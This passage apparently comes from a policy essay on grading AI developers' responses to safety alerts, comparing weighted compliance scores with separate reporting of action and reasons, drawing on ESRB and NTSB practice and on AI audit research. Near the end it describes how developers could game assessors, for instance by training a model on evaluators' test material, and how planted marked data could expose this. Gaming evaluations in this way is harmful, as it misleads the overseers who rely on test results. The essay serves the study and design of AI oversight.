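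- **What risk remains, and who in the company has accepted it?**

In the invented case, the developer declines to restrict access because its own tests found the model no better at hacking than others already on the market. This reason is relevant to the danger, since attackers could switch to another model. But the company may have run the tests before release, without the software tools that customers can now connect to the model, and the experts may have already read the results. In that case, the explanation would fail on evidence, on the version tested and on novelty, and the assessors should refuse it.

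They could reasonably accept the same explanation if independent testers had examined the current version and found that freely available models did just as well. The developer would have acted the same way in both cases, but here it would have better reasons.

The assessors should judge those reasons by what the developer knew when it declined. If the outside evaluation later finds the model harmless, that does not show that leaving access open was reasonable at the time.

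### How can one response earn three different grades?

Suppose the developer commissions the outside evaluation but leaves out one minor test, so the assessors grade it "largely compliant", worth 0.75. It reports incidents exactly as requested, which is worth 1. On the ESRB's scale, its overall grade then depends on how the assessors treat the request it declined:

| Treatment of the restriction on access | Calculation | Score | Overall grade |
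|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.925 | Fully compliant |
| Reasons refused | 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.425 | Partially compliant |
| Request left out | (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1) ÷ 0.5 | 0.85 | Largely compliant |

In all three cases, anyone can still use the model. "Fully compliant" would mislead a customer or a minister who took it to mean that the developer had restricted access. The European Banking Authority received the same grade without issuing its guidelines.

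"Partially compliant" is also misleading, because the ESRB's handbook defines it as meeting the most important requirements, and here the developer has refused the most important one without good reason. If the experts had given that request only 20% of the weight and kept the other two in the same proportion to each other, the developer would have scored 0.68 and been "largely compliant".

Leaving out a declined request hides the refusal completely. It would also let a developer raise its average by declining requests it expected to handle badly, unless the assessors left out only those the developer had good reason to decline.

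Scores for AI companies already show a similar effect. In the assessment by Wang and colleagues, the promise to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92.2%, and 14 of the 16 companies received full marks. Many of them had nothing to label because they did not make models that produce sound or images. The eight companies that did averaged 83.9%.

The decimals also suggest more accuracy than the judgements behind them support. Assessors who considered the missing test slightly more serious might grade the evaluation "partially compliant". The score would then be 0.85 if they accepted the reasons and 0.35 if they refused them, and the overall grade would fall by one step, to "largely compliant" or "materially non-compliant" respectively. Reasonable assessors could easily differ by that much. Barrett and colleagues described the strength of Google DeepMind's evidence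 in words, partly because any numbers would have been highly subjective.

### Report action and explanation separately

The simplest remedy is to publish what the developer did and whether its reasons were good enough as two separate results, without averaging them. If the assessors refused the developer's reasons, the entry for the invented alert would be:

| Request | Action | Reasons for inaction |
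|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Largely carried out | Not needed |
| Restriction on access (central) | Not carried out | Refused |
| Incident reports | Fully carried out | Not needed |

A body issuing alerts could replace the overall grade with a short statement, which would be more useful and take no longer to read. For example, it could write, "The developer declined the central request without good reason." If the assessors accepted the developer's reasons, it could write, "The response was adequate, but access to the model remains unrestricted."

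The NTSB already makes a similar distinction. According to its *Status Explanation*, a recommendation can end as "Acceptable Action" or "Acceptable Alternate Action" if the recipient did what was needed. It ends as "Reconsidered" if the recipient rejected it for reasons the Board agrees with, for example because the measure would not work or would create other problems. Other labels cover unacceptable action, recipients that never replied, and recommendations that events have overtaken. A reader can therefore usually tell a refusal the Board accepted from a completed measure, although "Reconsidered" also covers recipients that had complied before the Board wrote to them.

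If an alert body still wanted an overall pass or fail, it should not pass a developer that refuses the central request without good reason, however well it handles the others. The experts would have to name the central request in the alert, and should normally name only one, since otherwise they could make every request a condition for passing. The rule should also cover token measures, or a developer could escape it by blocking a handful of accounts.

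### When should the assessors look again?

An explanation accepted for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Google DeepMind's argument depended on models lacking certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues noted that developers are actively trying to improve some of them. They recommend that a safety argument state how long it is valid, justify that period, and describe what behaviour would make it invalid.

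Brundage and colleagues propose tying each audit finding to a specific model version, set of safeguards and release method. A finding would lapse automatically when a change undermined it. They acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

An alert body could avoid some of that difficulty by naming the events that would trigger a reassessment when it accepts an explanation. In the invented case, these could be a more capable version, new tools that let the model act on other computers, weaker safeguards, or a serious attack using the model. The acceptance should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, in case the developer makes a change that outsiders don't notice. The assessors would then need to reconsider only the reasons affected by the change.

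Until then, the request should stay open. The NTSB keeps a recommendation open until it believes the recipient has met its intent, and expects an update at least once a year. For an AI model, a year could be too long to wait, because the developer may release several new versions in that time.

### What could go wrong?

The experts may not know what the right response is. An alert can rest on a few worrying tests, and a measure that seems sensible on the first day may look useless or harmful a week later. For instance, restricting a model that is good at finding software flaws could also take it away from people who use it to fix those flaws. If the criteria were strict, the experts would then have to mark down a developer whose judgement was better than theirs.

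Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping an audit's goals stable while letting its methods change. For an alert, the stable goal could be to keep the model away from likely attackers until the results are in, and a developer could propose another way to achieve it. The panel should also be free to change its criteria or withdraw the alert, as long as it records when and why. This brings back some of the discretion that written criteria are meant to limit, but a visible change is better than holding a developer to a request that no longer makes sense.

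Developers could also learn to satisfy the assessors without reducing the danger, by writing polished answers to the questions above or training a model to do well on the evaluator's tests. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, and suggest planting marked data in the tests to reveal whether companies broke that promise. Assessors can also vary their checks and look for results in the real world. None of this would stop a determined company from hiding information, especially if the assessors saw only what it chose to show them.

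Cost would limit how often anyone could use the method. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit, in which auditors take most company statements at face value, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one based mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more. Checking three requests should be cheaper than a full audit, but assessors would have to be available at a few days' notice, and paying them to stand by is expensive. Developers would also face burdens, including the risk that an assessor leaks or misuses information.

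An alert body could therefore keep the full procedure for urgent alerts about severe harm and use a simpler one for the rest. Under the simpler one, the developer would still have to reply by a deadline and give reasons for anything it declined to do. The assessors would publish the reply with a note on which statements they had checked, and would give no grade if they had checked none.
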